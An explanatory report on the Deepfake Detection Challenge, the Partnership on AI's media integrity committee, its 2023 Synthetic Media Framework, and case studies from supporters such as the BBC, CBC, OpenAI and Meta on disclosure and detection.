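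## The Deepfake Detection Challenge and the media integrity steering committee

On 5 September 2019, PAI joined Facebook, Microsoft and researchers from several universities in announcing the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest to write software that detects AI face swaps in videos. Facebook commissioned the videos and committed more than $10 million to the data, research collaborations and prizes (Facebook, 2019). Amazon's cloud computing division later offered up to $1 million in computing credits, and Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, hosted the leaderboard.

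Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, did not think deepfakes were a big problem on its platforms yet, but he wanted to prepare in advance. He told Kahn that researchers were putting far more effort into making fake videos than into detecting them (Kahn, 2020, *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*).

### What the committee could decide

PAI oversaw the contest through a new AI and Media Integrity Steering Committee. The committee grew out of an expert group that Facebook had co-chaired with WITNESS, a nonprofit that helps people use video to defend human rights. By December 2019 it had nine member organisations, including Facebook, whose own project the committee was overseeing. Three were technology companies (Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft) and three were media organisations (the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times). The others were WITNESS,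 First Draft (which worked on misinformation) and XPRIZE (which runs prize contests).

PAI's account of the committee's powers became more modest. In September 2019, PAI promised that the committee and associated organisations would be "independently overseeing" the contest, including its governance and scoring. Three months later, PAI's *On AI & Media Integrity* described the committee as "guiding" governance and "helping to shape" the scoring, the leaderboard and the rules on access to the models.

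According to WITNESS (2020), one of its members, the committee worked on the scoring and judging criteria, the allocation of the prize fund and the terms for sharing entries. PAI had formed the committee too late for it to have a say in how Facebook built the dataset. This was a serious limit, since the data determined which kinds of fake the contestants' models would learn to recognise.

### Actors, clips and test sets

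Facebook hired 3,426 actors who agreed to let software alter their faces. They recorded about 38 days of footage, indoors and outdoors, without professional lighting. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) explained that most earlier collections used people who had never agreed to take part, and that nearly all had fewer than 100 faces. Facebook ran short of time and computing power, so it used only 960 of its actors in the finished dataset, which was still far larger than any other.

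Most of the fakes came from a type of neural network called an autoencoder. One part, the encoder, learns to compress pictures of two people into a short description of features such as pose and lighting. Each person has a separate decoder, which learns to rebuild that person's face from the description. To make a fake, the software passes a picture of one person through the encoder and then through the other person's decoder. This produces the second person's face in the first person's pose, and the software blends that face into the original video. Training the network for one pair of actors took about a day on one graphics processor, and Facebook trained it for 6,683 pairs. Facebook also used several other methods, including some less realistic ones to represent low-effort fakes.

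Facebook cut the videos into ten-second clips and divided them into sets with no actors in common. Contestants could download the training clips, but not those in either test set.

| Set | Clips | Fakes | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 100,000 | 486 actors | Contestants trained their models on it |
| Public test | 4,000 | 2,000 | 214 other actors and one new method of face swapping | Gave the scores on the leaderboard during the contest |
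| Hidden test | 10,000 | 5,000 | Half showed a further 260 actors, and half came from the internet | Decided the winners after the contest closed |

Facebook also altered about 79 per cent of the staged test clips, for example by blurring them, lowering their resolution or adding a dog mask. It marked some genuine clips with the logos of YouTube channels that post deepfakes, to catch any model that had learned to recognise the logos instead of the fakes.

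### The log-loss score

For each clip, a model had to give a probability, *p*, that the clip was fake. The organisers ranked the models by log loss, where a lower score is better:

log loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *n* is the number of clips, and *y* is 1 for a fake clip and 0 for a genuine one. The loss for a single clip is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label.

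Suppose a model gives a fake clip a probability of 0.9 of being fake. Its loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. If it also gives 0.9 to a genuine clip, it has given the right answer a probability of only 0.1, so its loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.303. One confident mistake adds about as much loss as 22 equally confident correct answers. A model that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.693.

### The results

According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 teams had submitted 35,109 models by the closing date of 31 March 2020. Each team could enter two of its models for the final evaluation. About 40 per cent of the final scores were worse than the score for answering 0.5 for every video. Selim Seferbekov, a machine learning engineer at the mapping company Mapbox, won the top prize of $500,000, half the total prize money.

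Facebook reported that the best model on the public test set was 82.56 per cent accurate, and that a different model was best on the hidden set, at 65.18 per cent. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) showed that the leader on the public set fell from about 83 per cent to about 57 per cent on the hidden set and finished 905th. The winner, Seferbekov's model, had been fourth on the public set and fell from about 82 to about 65 per cent.

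Facebook also seems to have calculated the percentages from log loss instead of counting how many clips each model judged correctly. Seferbekov's log loss on the hidden set was 0.42798, and e^−0.42798 is 0.6518, which matches the reported figure to four digits. On that scale, a model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.65 for every clip would score 65 per cent, even though it was right every time. Kahn reported that the winning model was right 65 per cent of the time, and the Partnership on AI's *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*, from July 2020, gave the figure as the share of fakes detected. If Facebook did convert the log loss, neither description is correct, and the true share of correct answers may well have been higher.

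The drop was real, and it came from the internet clips. On the staged half of the hidden set, Seferbekov's log loss was 0.198, which converts to 82 per cent. That is about the same as his public result, although the actors and some of the distortions were new. On the internet half, his log loss was 0.661, barely better than answering 0.5 every time. The third-place model scored 0.704 on those clips, which is worse than a constant answer of 0.5.

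The models had still learned something that applied to internet videos. Given one fake and one genuine clip, the best would have scored the fake higher about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Their log loss was poor partly because they were too confident when wrong. Dolhansky and colleagues concluded that a model trained only on the staged clips could help analyse suspicious videos, but that detection remained unsolved.

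### The disqualified team

A team called All Faces Are Real, not Seferbekov, led the preliminary standings. Facebook disqualified the winning entries of that team and the runner-up for using outside data. The rules allowed outside data if it was free to all contestants and the team posted it on the contest's forum before the deadline. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020) reports that All Faces Are Real had used a public collection of photographs and YouTube videos whose licence allowed commercial reuse.

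The team said that Facebook then asked it to provide permission from the people in the pictures, whom the team had no way of identifying. Facebook and Kaggle told the team that it had met the rule on outside data but broken a separate one on documenting winning entries. Other contestants had found the rules unclear too. Seferbekov himself had asked about YouTube videos and got no answer for three months.

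The principle behind Facebook's requirement was reasonable, because a person who uploads a video can license it without the consent of everyone who appears in it. But Facebook should have explained the requirement before people spent months on their entries. Facebook's own hidden test also included thousands of clips from the internet, and the company reported consent only for the actors. The team described discussions with Facebook and Kaggle. Synced mentioned no role for PAI's committee, although the committee's work included the judging criteria.

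### False alarms where fakes are rare

Half of the test clips were fake, but Dolhansky and colleagues noted that the proportion on a real platform may be less than one in a million. At that rate, a much larger share of the clips the same detector flags would be false alarms.

Suppose a platform receives a million clips, of which 100 are fake. A detector that correctly classifies 99 per cent of fakes and 99 per cent of genuine clips would flag 99 fakes. It would also flag 1 per cent of the 999,900 genuine clips, or 9,999, so only about one flagged clip in 100 would be fake.

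The contest's models were much weaker than that. When Seferbekov's model was set so strictly that it caught only a tenth of the fakes among the internet clips, 98 per cent of the clips it flagged were fake. If half of the internet clips were fake, as in the test set overall, it wrongly flagged about 0.2 per cent of the genuine ones. On the imaginary platform, it would find 10 fakes and wrongly flag about 2,000 genuine clips. At a setting that caught 90 per cent of the fakes, it would find 90 and wrongly flag about 770,000 genuine clips.

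Dolhansky and colleagues proposed a measure that takes this into account, called weighted precision:

weighted precision = TP / (TP + α × FP)

TP is the number of fakes that the detector flags, FP is the number of genuine clips it flags, and α is the ratio of genuine clips to fakes in real life divided by the same ratio in the test. If the test has one genuine clip per fake and the platform has 9,999, α is 9,999. The organisers didn't use this measure to rank the models because it could be extremely small and rather noisy.

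The same detector is much more useful to someone who already has reason to suspect a video. If half of the videos that reach a fact-checker are fake, 99 per cent of its alarms will be correct. PAI therefore advised platforms to use detectors to choose clips for human review, not to decide whether a clip was fake.

### The committee's advice and what the organisers did

PAI published the committee's report on 12 March 2020, less than three weeks before the contest closed. Claire Leibowicz, who led PAI's work on the media, summarised the report's main aim on PAI's website in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2020). She wrote that journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups needed more access to detection tools, while people making malicious fakes should have none.

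The committee recommended publishing papers about the winning methods but delaying the code and trained models by perhaps six months to a year, while licensing them to trusted organisations immediately. The organisers did not follow this advice. The contest's rules required prizewinners to make their work open source, and in June 2020 Facebook was already helping them release their code. VentureBeat quoted Schroepfer as saying of the dataset's release that a reasonably good starting point for researchers was probably more important at that stage than worrying about attacks on detectors.

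Schroepfer told Kahn that Facebook's engineers would borrow ideas from the winning model for the company's own platform but not use the same software, partly so that people could not work out how to trick Facebook's detector. Journalists who used the open models had no such protection. The terms for sharing entries were one of the few matters the committee had a say in, so this outcome suggests that its influence was weak.

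The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) lists the report's other recommendations, and the organisers acted on some of them:

- **Testing by attack.** The committee wanted experts to try to break the detectors. Researchers from three universities, in Munich, Oxford and Singapore, did this with the winning models before their release. Meta did not credit PAI with the idea, which is common practice in computer security.
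- **Realistic scoring.** The committee wanted scores to reflect how rare fakes are. Facebook's researchers reported weighted precision with α set to 100, but awarded the prizes by log loss.
- **Usable tools.** The committee wanted some of the prize money to reward good design and clear explanations of results. All of it went to the five models with the lowest log loss.
- **Early consultation.** The committee wanted outsiders to advise on a dataset before anyone built it. By then this could only help a future contest.

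PAI continued the work itself in May 2020 with workshops for about 40 people from journalism, human rights, technology and related fields. Participants also wanted help with simpler deceptions, such as a genuine video with a false caption. WITNESS cited a survey of coronavirus fact-checks in which 59 per cent of the videos were existing footage that someone had reworked or taken out of context. Many of these contained no swapped face, so a face-swap detector would not help the viewer. Participants asked for a way to search for earlier copies of a video, as people already could with images.

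### The dilemma of sharing detectors

The disagreement over releasing the winning models was an example of a wider problem that Leibowicz and colleagues called the detection dilemma. The more people can use a detector, the more people can also learn to evade it. After consulting ten specialists from the media, technology companies and human rights work, they described five levels of exposure, from the most open to the most secret:

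- **A published trained model.** Forgers can run it themselves and adjust their fakes until it no longer notices them. Some generators already learn by trying to fool a second network that looks for fakes, and a published detector can take that network's place.
- **Unlimited queries.** Forgers can't see inside the detector, but they can keep submitting slightly altered copies of a fake until one passes.
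- **A published design without the trained weights.** Forgers must have the data, skill and computing power to train their own version.
- **Controlled access.** Only approved users can submit clips, and the host can limit their number or withdraw access. A forger may still steal a password.
- **Private use.** One organisation keeps the detector to itself and may not even disclose that it exists.

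Leibowicz and colleagues calculated that a forger could beat a detector that is 99.9 per cent accurate after an average of 1,000 attempts. This assumes that each altered copy has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of passing. But copies of the same clip are so alike that their chances are not fully independent, so the real number could be much higher, or lower if the forger can learn from the detector's answers what to change. Limits on queries still help, because at ten queries a day, 1,000 attempts would take more than three months.

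Using a detector can also give information away. If a platform labels a fake immediately, its maker learns that this version failed and can try another. A delayed response reveals less, and one that doesn't identify the clip reveals even less. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore suggested keeping the best detectors for videos that could affect millions of people, and giving more users access to weaker ones. Civil society organisations would vet and train these users and pass the most dangerous clips on to people with better tools.

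Some security researchers argue that publishing a system's flaws is the best way to make later systems stronger. Leibowicz and colleagues replied that fraud prevention often depends on a period of secrecy. But they also thought too much secrecy would discourage research and leave most defenders with outdated tools, so they recommended a balance between openness and secrecy without defining exactly what it should be.

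The benefit of keeping detectors secret depends on the forger. An intelligence agency could probably steal a detector or build a similar one, and a teenager with a phone app would not bother to test a fake against one. But if an amateur programmer used a published detector to improve a free video editor, the teenager's fakes would become harder to detect. Withholding trained detectors would at least slow this down. Leibowicz and colleagues also wanted the makers of such apps to mark their output, an approach PAI later developed in its synthetic media framework.

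Controlled access requires someone to decide who counts as trusted. PAI suggested that a neutral body "such as PAI" could do this, though some applicants might doubt PAI's neutrality because companies hold half of its board seats. Vetting also costs money, and Leibowicz and colleagues warned that without enough investment, people in poorer countries would have little access to detectors.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

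Detectors still do much worse on deepfakes in circulation than on test sets that researchers make. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested them on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, collected in 2024 from social media and users of a detection service. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. The AUC of leading open-source models was 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that lost half of a near-perfect score would do little better than chance.

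Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than human forensic analysts. None reached 90 per cent accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). On the imaginary platform with 100 fakes in a million clips, a detector that correctly classified 90 per cent of the fakes and 90 per cent of the real clips would raise roughly 1,100 false alarms for every fake it found. The commercial products' results were well below what their makers advertised, according to *VendorBench-100* (2026). These products may have improved since 2024, but the tools for making fakes have improved too.

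*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reviews other tests with similar results. In one, simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors. In another, the leading detectors performed close to chance on images that had fooled people. High scores on older tests can also be misleading. Later analysis of GenImage, a collection of millions of images, found that differences in compression and resolution had distorted its results. Facebook had tried to catch a similar shortcut in 2019 with its YouTube logos.

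Journalists need more from detection tools than better accuracy. WITNESS (2025) urged developers to build tools that are easy to use, draw on diverse data, receive regular updates and explain their results clearly. It had made several of the same requests to PAI's committee in 2019.

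## What the synthetic media framework of 2023 asks of builders, creators and distributors

In 2022 the Partnership on AI (PAI) began writing guidance under which the people who make and publish synthetic media would tell the audience that it is synthetic, rather than relying on detectors to identify it afterwards. *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, known as the Framework, came out on 27 February 2023. It contains 20 recommended practices for builders, who make the technology; creators, who use it; and distributors, such as broadcasters and social media platforms.

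### A year of drafting

PAI first planned a "Synthetic Media Code of Conduct". Its *PAI Developing Ethical Guidelines for Synthetic Media* named WITNESS, Adobe and Microsoft as leaders of the work. Drafting ran from January 2022 to January 2023, according to the questions and answers in the framework's web version, *PAI’s Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*. A working group and the media integrity steering committee each met every two weeks. PAI deliberately limited the role of policymakers and had the main say over the wording.

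By the summer of 2022, PAI had held seven convenings and more than 25 sessions with individual stakeholders, as it reported in *PAI Seeks Public Comment on the Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022). It was still asking the public basic questions, including how to treat consent, what disclosure could mean for open-source projects and how to make the code more concrete.

According to its launch announcement, *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*, PAI worked with more than 50 organisations to refine the text and received input from more than 100 contributors. The larger figure seems to count everyone who gave feedback, including individuals, so a 2024 PAI document's reference to "over 100 institutions" is probably a slip.

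The draft that PAI put out for comment, *Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022), was stricter than the final text in several places.

| Subject | Draft, summer 2022 | Final text, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | "we will operate in an ethical and responsible way" | The parties "will seek to advance" such behaviour |
| Builders and disclosure | Require disclosure of synthetic elements that affect a work's impact | "Take steps to provide disclosure mechanisms" |
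| Data for training detectors | Commit to sharing it | Support research into what to share |
| Builders' usage policies | Adhere to them, enforce them and report on them | Expect users to adhere to them, and "seek to enforce" them |
| Platforms' detection of fakes | Publish detection and error rates | No public reporting |

The last change matters most, because published error rates would have let outsiders compare platforms. PAI didn't explain the changes in its account of the process, so it is unclear whether companies asked for them. One revision made the text stricter. Under the draft, news organisations were not to misrepresent sources "with the intent to deceive", whereas the final version calls for labelling so clear that no reasonable viewer could take a synthetic item for a real one.

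The ten launch supporters were Adobe, OpenAI, TikTok, the dating app Bumble, the broadcasters BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, three start-ups that sell synthetic video or voices (Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher), and WITNESS, the only civil society group among them. Microsoft had helped lead the project but joined only in June 2023, together with Meta, as Axios reported in *Meta and Microsoft join AI standards group on "synthetic media"*. Google followed. The technology nonprofit Meedan, Code for Africa, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the child safety organisation Thorn and the image authentication company Truepic then joined as a group, bringing the total to 18.

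### The practices for each group

The Framework covers realistic images, audio and video, and leaves out text. Under the first three practices, all organisations should work together on research, public education and policy proposals, keep refining the distinction between responsible and harmful uses, and take reasonable steps when someone uses synthetic media to cause harm. The other 17 practices depend on an organisation's role, and a company such as a social media platform can have more than one role.

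- **Builders (six practices)** should explain what their tools can do and what the risks are, give users ways to disclose synthetic content, and make "best efforts" to put hidden signals into their models and outputs. They should also publish a policy on ethical use.
- **Creators (two practices)** should be open about consent and about their own ethical rules, and disclose synthetic elements, especially where not knowing about them would change how people understand the work. People who commission synthetic media count as creators too.
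- **All distributors (two practices)** should disclose synthetic content when they detect it confidently, and publish a policy that they will follow.
- **Publishers that choose their own content (four practices)**, such as broadcasters, should also label clearly, obtain consent, correct mistakes promptly and work towards recording where all their material comes from.
- **Platforms that host other people's content (three practices)** should look for harmful synthetic media, respond promptly by labelling it, showing it to fewer people or removing it, and teach users what the rules allow.

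One practice asks builders to make manipulation in their output "as forensically detectable as possible", "without stifling innovation in photorealism". These two aims conflict, and a company that makes its synthetic images harder to tell from photographs can claim to be following the second.

### Why PAI did not ban categories

PAI lists five responsible uses (entertainment, art, satire, education and research) and 14 harms, including fraud, bullying, espionage, market manipulation and sexual content made without consent. It also lists six techniques that can be used responsibly or harmfully, such as showing a real person saying something they never said. A film-maker might do this in a historical drama, and a fraudster might do it to fake a call from a chief executive. Banning the technique would stop the film-maker as well as the fraudster, and a blanket exemption for satire would protect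 anyone who claimed a fake was a joke.

WITNESS's *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023) adds the opposite danger, that people may call legitimate work malicious to suppress it. WITNESS favoured remedies that don't depend on the maker's intent, such as disclosure, since a satirist and a propagandist can both add a label.

The Partnership on AI (2023) also told the US Federal Election Commission that its community preferred to focus on harm rather than intent, though the discussion was still going on. A platform usually can't tell why someone made a video, and a parody can mislead voters even if nobody meant it to. But a platform that focuses on harm has to predict it, because waiting for evidence means acting too late. PAI did not apply its preference consistently, since in the same comment it supported a rule against "deliberately false" AI content in campaign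 advertisements, which is a test of intent.

### Consent

The framework asks creators to tell their audience how they obtained informed consent from the people they depict, except when the work has "reasonable artistic, satirical, or expressive ends". PAI did not define "reasonable". The draft had told creators to ensure consent, without an exception for satire.

Publishers have a stricter duty to make sure that both the creator and the people depicted have agreed to distribution, even if those people had already agreed to the media being created. This practice has no exception for satire, so on a literal reading a comedy programme would need a politician's permission to broadcast a synthetic parody of them. PAI probably didn't intend that result. Builders and platforms have no duty concerning consent, although a builder is often the only party that could ask for proof of it before the fake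 is made. In Leibowicz and Cardona's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025), PAI advised organisations to seek consent even for publicly available data.

### From a hidden signal to a label

Direct disclosure is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a caption or a spoken warning. Indirect disclosure is a signal in the file that software reads. The two work best together, because a platform can use the signal to decide where to put a visible label.

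Suppose someone makes a picture with an image generator and uploads it to a platform. The generator can add an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels that people can't see but a matching detector can find. It can also attach metadata that records how the picture was made, and sign it cryptographically so that others can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since. C2PA, an open standard that grew out of work by Adobe, Microsoft and others, uses signed metadata. The platform runs the watermark detector or checks the signature, and labels the picture if it finds that AI made it.

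Partnership on AI's *Building a Glossary for Synthetic Media Transparency Methods* describes a third method, which doesn't change the file. The builder calculates a fingerprint of each output and stores it in a database, where a platform can look for a match. Some fingerprints still match after small edits. The method still works if the metadata is removed, but somebody has to store and share a fingerprint for every item the tool produces.

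The chain can break in four places:

- **At the tool.** Some generators add no signal, and a programmer can delete the step that adds it from open-source software.
- **On the way.** A screenshot leaves the metadata behind, and editing can damage a watermark.
- **At the platform.** A platform that doesn't support the standard will ignore the metadata. It also needs the right detector to find a watermark, and the builder may keep that detector private so that forgers can't practise against it.
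- **With the viewer.** People may overlook a label, misunderstand it or distrust the company that applied it.

A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a picture is genuine. If reputable companies label nearly everything they generate, viewers may even trust an unlabelled fake more. PAI admitted in the Framework that nobody yet knew how to make disclosure durable.

### A cloned voice in a campaign advertisement

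In May 2023, within months of the framework's launch, Donald Trump's campaign released a clip with fake voices of Elon Musk and George Soros, according to Truthout's *FEC faces calls to regulate deceptive AI in campaign ads*. An invented case shows how the practices divide the work. A candidate for mayor wants a video in which his rival appears to promise, in a cloned voice, to close the town's hospital. She never said this, but his campaign thinks it is a fair summary of her budget.

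The company that sells the voice-cloning tool is the builder. It should tell the campaign about the risks, offer a way to add a notice, and try to embed a watermark in the audio. It should also have a usage policy and try to enforce it. If the policy forbids cloning people's voices without their consent, the company has grounds to refuse the job, but PAI does not tell it to forbid such cloning or to check whose voice a customer has uploaded.

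PAI came to see this as a gap. In January 2024, some New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The company whose tool reportedly made the voice later banned the account. In *How the risk of synthetic media that affects global election information* (2024), PAI argued that human moderation when the recording was being created might have stopped it.

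The campaign and its advertising agency are both creators. They should disclose that the voice is synthetic, because otherwise viewers will believe that the rival made the promise. An on-screen caption would not reach people who only listen. PAI noticed this problem in a Pakistani video from 2024, in which a clone of the jailed politician Imran Khan's voice addressed his supporters in Urdu, but the label was in English. PAI recommended a spoken notice in the language of the recording. The rival has not consented, so the campaign would have to argue that its advertisement is reasonable political expression.

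The local television station should label the advertisement so clearly that no reasonable viewer could think the voice was real. It should also get the rival's consent before broadcasting it. She is unlikely to agree, so a station that followed the framework literally would reject the advertisement.

The campaign also posts the video on a social media platform. If the platform finds the watermark, it can be confident enough to add a label. It must then decide whether the video is harmful. PAI's list of harms includes damaging a candidate's reputation with false statements, which seems to fit this video. The platform can leave the video up with the label, show it to fewer people or remove it. PAI does not specify which of these the platform should do or how quickly.

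A fake recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka appeared days before the 2023 election, during a 48-hour period when parties could not campaign, so his party struggled to rebut it. PAI later suggested that the Framework should advise platforms to remove unverified content immediately during such periods.

If the campaign instead downloads an open model and runs it on its own computer, no company can refuse the job and the file may carry no signal. The platform can then rely only on its own detectors and complaints from the rival. PAI called this the "openness dilemma" and conceded in 2024 that the Framework lacked specific guidance on it.

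### What supporters undertake

The Framework's supporters formally agree to take part in a group that discusses it and to contribute a case example or analysis every year. In 2023 they were also to attend one or two meetings. A supporter could meet all of these obligations without adopting any of the 20 practices, and PAI "will not be auditing or certifying organizations". The obligations are narrower than MIT Technology Review suggested when it described the launch supporters as companies that had committed to the guidance. In its launch statement, the BBC promised only to reflect the work in its editorial guidelines "as appropriate".

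PAI compares the Framework to "a constitution, not a set of laws", but unlike many constitutions, it can't be enforced by courts. PAI promised to revise the text each year, but the web version that lists case studies from all 18 supporters still has the practices of February 2023. The yearly case study also seems to have become a single one, because Partnership on AI's *Towards Responsible AI Content* describes each supporter as having committed to one in-depth study.

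### Criticism and replies

Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that "voluntary guidelines and principles rarely work". He argued that OpenAI might restrict its tools, but companies outside the agreement could let people make what they liked. His example was Stability AI, whose image generator Stable Diffusion is open source. He wanted watermarks to be mandatory, and he wanted Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft to ban from their clouds and app stores any service that lets people make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes.

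The second demand is harder for PAI to answer. All four companies are Partners, PAI lists such images among the harms, and it counts app stores as builders. It could have recommended the ban without any outsider's help, but it gave app stores only the same general advice as every other builder.

PAI has largely conceded Farid's wider point. It told the election commission that "self-regulation is not sufficient to deal with malicious synthetic media", and WITNESS stressed that the Framework does not replace legislation. Both argue that imperfect measures still help, which PAI compared to locking a car that a determined thief could break into anyway. That argument is fair for casual misuse, since most people use whatever tool is easiest and won't bother to strip its signals, but it is much weaker for a political operative or a fraud ring. WITNESS also valued the division of duties, because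 viewers can't be expected to spot good fakes unaided and creators should not carry all the blame.

Axios suspected a different motive, observing that technology companies generally write joint guidelines to head off formal regulation. PAI's support for an election rule is evidence against that motive in PAI itself, but weaker evidence about its supporters, because the comment did not speak for Partners. Leibowicz (2025), in *Regulating Reality*, acknowledged that PAI's closeness to industry frustrated some people, but replied that most Partners are civil society organisations, many of which want to work with companies. She led the Framework at PAI, so this is an insider's defence. Some governments have meanwhile stopped relying on voluntary action. By November 2026, labels were compulsory for some advertisements in the EU, India, China and New York, according to Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure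 label*.

Other critics objected to what PAI had left out. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, which had by then left PAI, pointed out that the framework did not mention toxic material in training data. Ilke Demir, a researcher at Intel, wanted details of how companies trained their models, and noted that the list of harms would not cover a generator that always drew white people. PAI had chosen to concentrate on how people make and share media, but leaving out training data is hard to justify for sexual images of children, because labeling an image does little for the victim. In 2025 PAI advised builders to check their training data for these images.

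Farid also asked why companies that admitted the technology could do serious harm were not asking, "Should we do this in the first place?" In its 2021 white paper, PAI had urged research leaders to discuss a project's consequences while it was still an idea. None of the Framework's six practices for builders includes deciding not to build.

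## What companies reported about using the synthetic media framework

PAI could not make its supporters follow the Framework, but it required them to report on it. PAI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) explained that this requirement was one way to make up for the lack of accountability in voluntary rules. PAI hoped that civil society groups would use the reports to hold companies to account. It also conceded that technology companies often promote voluntary rules to stave off regulation.

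### One template, three rounds

Every supporter filled in the same template, with headings for its background, the challenge, its objective, the practices it applied, the obstacles, the benefits and the lessons. Each chose its own subject, which could be as broad as a company policy or as narrow as one disputed video. PAI's staff pressed supporters for more detail and then drew their own conclusions from the collected responses.

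PAI published eleven cases on 12 March 2024, ten from the launch supporters and one of its own about elections. On 19 November 2024, it released five more, mainly about direct disclosure, from Meta, Microsoft, Truepic, Thorn and researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Partnership on AI, 2024). Google, Meedan and Code for Africa each added one in 2025. Without PAI's own case, the total of 19 falls to 18, which matches the "18 supporters" in PAI's June 2025 summary. PAI then stopped collecting cases in that format, as it announced in *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*.

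Five of the 18 cases came from nonprofits and the Stanford researchers, who mostly analysed other people's media. Code for Africa, for example, examined a South African party's election advertisement from May 2024 that showed a computer-generated national flag burning. It argued that a label could have kept attention on the party's message. The Stanford researchers pointed out that sexual images of children do harm as soon as someone makes them, so a label can't prevent the harm. In the other 13 cases, companies and broadcasters described their own work.

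### Two broadcasters and their anonymous sources

The BBC and CBC News, part of Canada's public broadcaster, faced nearly the same choice and made opposite decisions. In 2022 the BBC commissioned a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members traditionally keep their identities private. The producers got the interviewees' consent and used AI to replace their faces, as the BBC described in Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024). Blurring the faces would have hidden the interviewees' emotions and might have made them look like suspects. The narrator explained the technique at the start, and a caption appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. Disclosure added no cost, but the face swaps did, and the crew had to film all the key interviews on one day so that conditions matched.

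CBC was preparing a report on online romance fraud. One victim, a teacher in his early fifties, would speak only if CBC hid his identity. Producers found software that could turn footage of him into a virtual person of similar age, with a different voice but the same tone and emotions. CBC's standards office rejected the idea. In Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024), CBC explained that it didn't know how the software company used private data, or how likely the invented face was to resemble a real person. It also thought viewers would judge the man's personality from a face that wasn't his, even if CBC labeled the face as invented. CBC later adopted a general rule against using AI to create voices or likenesses for confidential sources.

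The Framework allowed both decisions. It recommends consent and disclosure but gives no guidance on when a broadcaster should use synthetic media. Each organisation relied on its own editorial standards, and CBC said its own were stricter than PAI's. The BBC's programme aired on 7 December 2022, almost three months before PAI launched the Framework. The BBC was already involved in PAI's media work, so it may have known the draft, but the programme can't show what difference the finished text made.

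The two broadcasters disagreed mainly about whether viewers would understand the disclosure, but the BBC had not studied its audience's reaction, and CBC said it had no data on the risk of misleading people. An experiment comparing a blurred face with a swapped and captioned one would have helped them more than further guidance.

### OpenAI's choice of signal

OpenAI wanted to be able to tell whether an image came from DALL·E 3, its image generator. It considered metadata and watermarks but thought both were too easy to remove or evade, so it started with a classifier, a model that examines the picture itself. According to Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024), the classifier was over 99 per cent accurate on unmodified images in OpenAI's early internal tests, and over 95 per cent accurate after common changes such as cropping. OpenAI did not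 give a separate false-alarm rate.

OpenAI planned to let only trusted testers use the classifier at first, partly because an earlier tool for detecting AI-written text had failed. It released that tool in January 2023 with warnings about its limits, then withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy and concerns that people were relying on it for important decisions. PAI singled out this account as the kind of honest reflection it wanted from supporters.

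OpenAI also criticised the Framework for ignoring the trade-offs between its aims. It gave builders no guidance on whether to put durability ahead of openness, or on who should have access to a detector. PAI's staff had written about access to detectors in 2021, but the Framework did not include that work.

PAI's title for the case overstated what OpenAI had done, because a classifier adds nothing to an image and OpenAI had not yet released this one. By the time PAI published the case, OpenAI had also started adding C2PA metadata to DALL·E images, despite having described the metadata's weaknesses.

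### Meta's label and Google's research

In May 2024 Meta began labelling images, video and audio "Made with AI" when it found standard signals of AI use in the file or when users said they had used AI. The Decoder's *Meta responds to criticism, changes 'Made with AI' label to 'AI info'* reports that photographers complained the label appeared on real photographs after simple edits. On 1 July Meta said it would change the wording to "AI info", according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). The new label is less likely to discredit a genuine photograph but is less informative, because it covers both retouched photographs and images generated entirely by AI.

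Other supporters had similar problems. The Partnership on AI reported in *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content* that many people read an AI label as a judgment about whether something is true. One platform found that most AI edits were cosmetic or artistic. Another found that many creators didn't know they had used AI, which makes it risky to rely on them to label their own work.

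Meta's figures suggest that few people see information that requires clicking on the label. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook displayed the label more than 380 billion times, and users clicked on it or took some other action over 26 million times, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). That is about one action for every 15,000 displays, and the rate on Instagram was similar. Meta called the engagement "notable". The figures don't show how many people noticed the label, since they could read it without clicking.

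Meta introduced these labels after a recommendation from its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions. Meta's report to PAI is therefore better evidence of what went wrong with the labels than of how the Framework influenced them.

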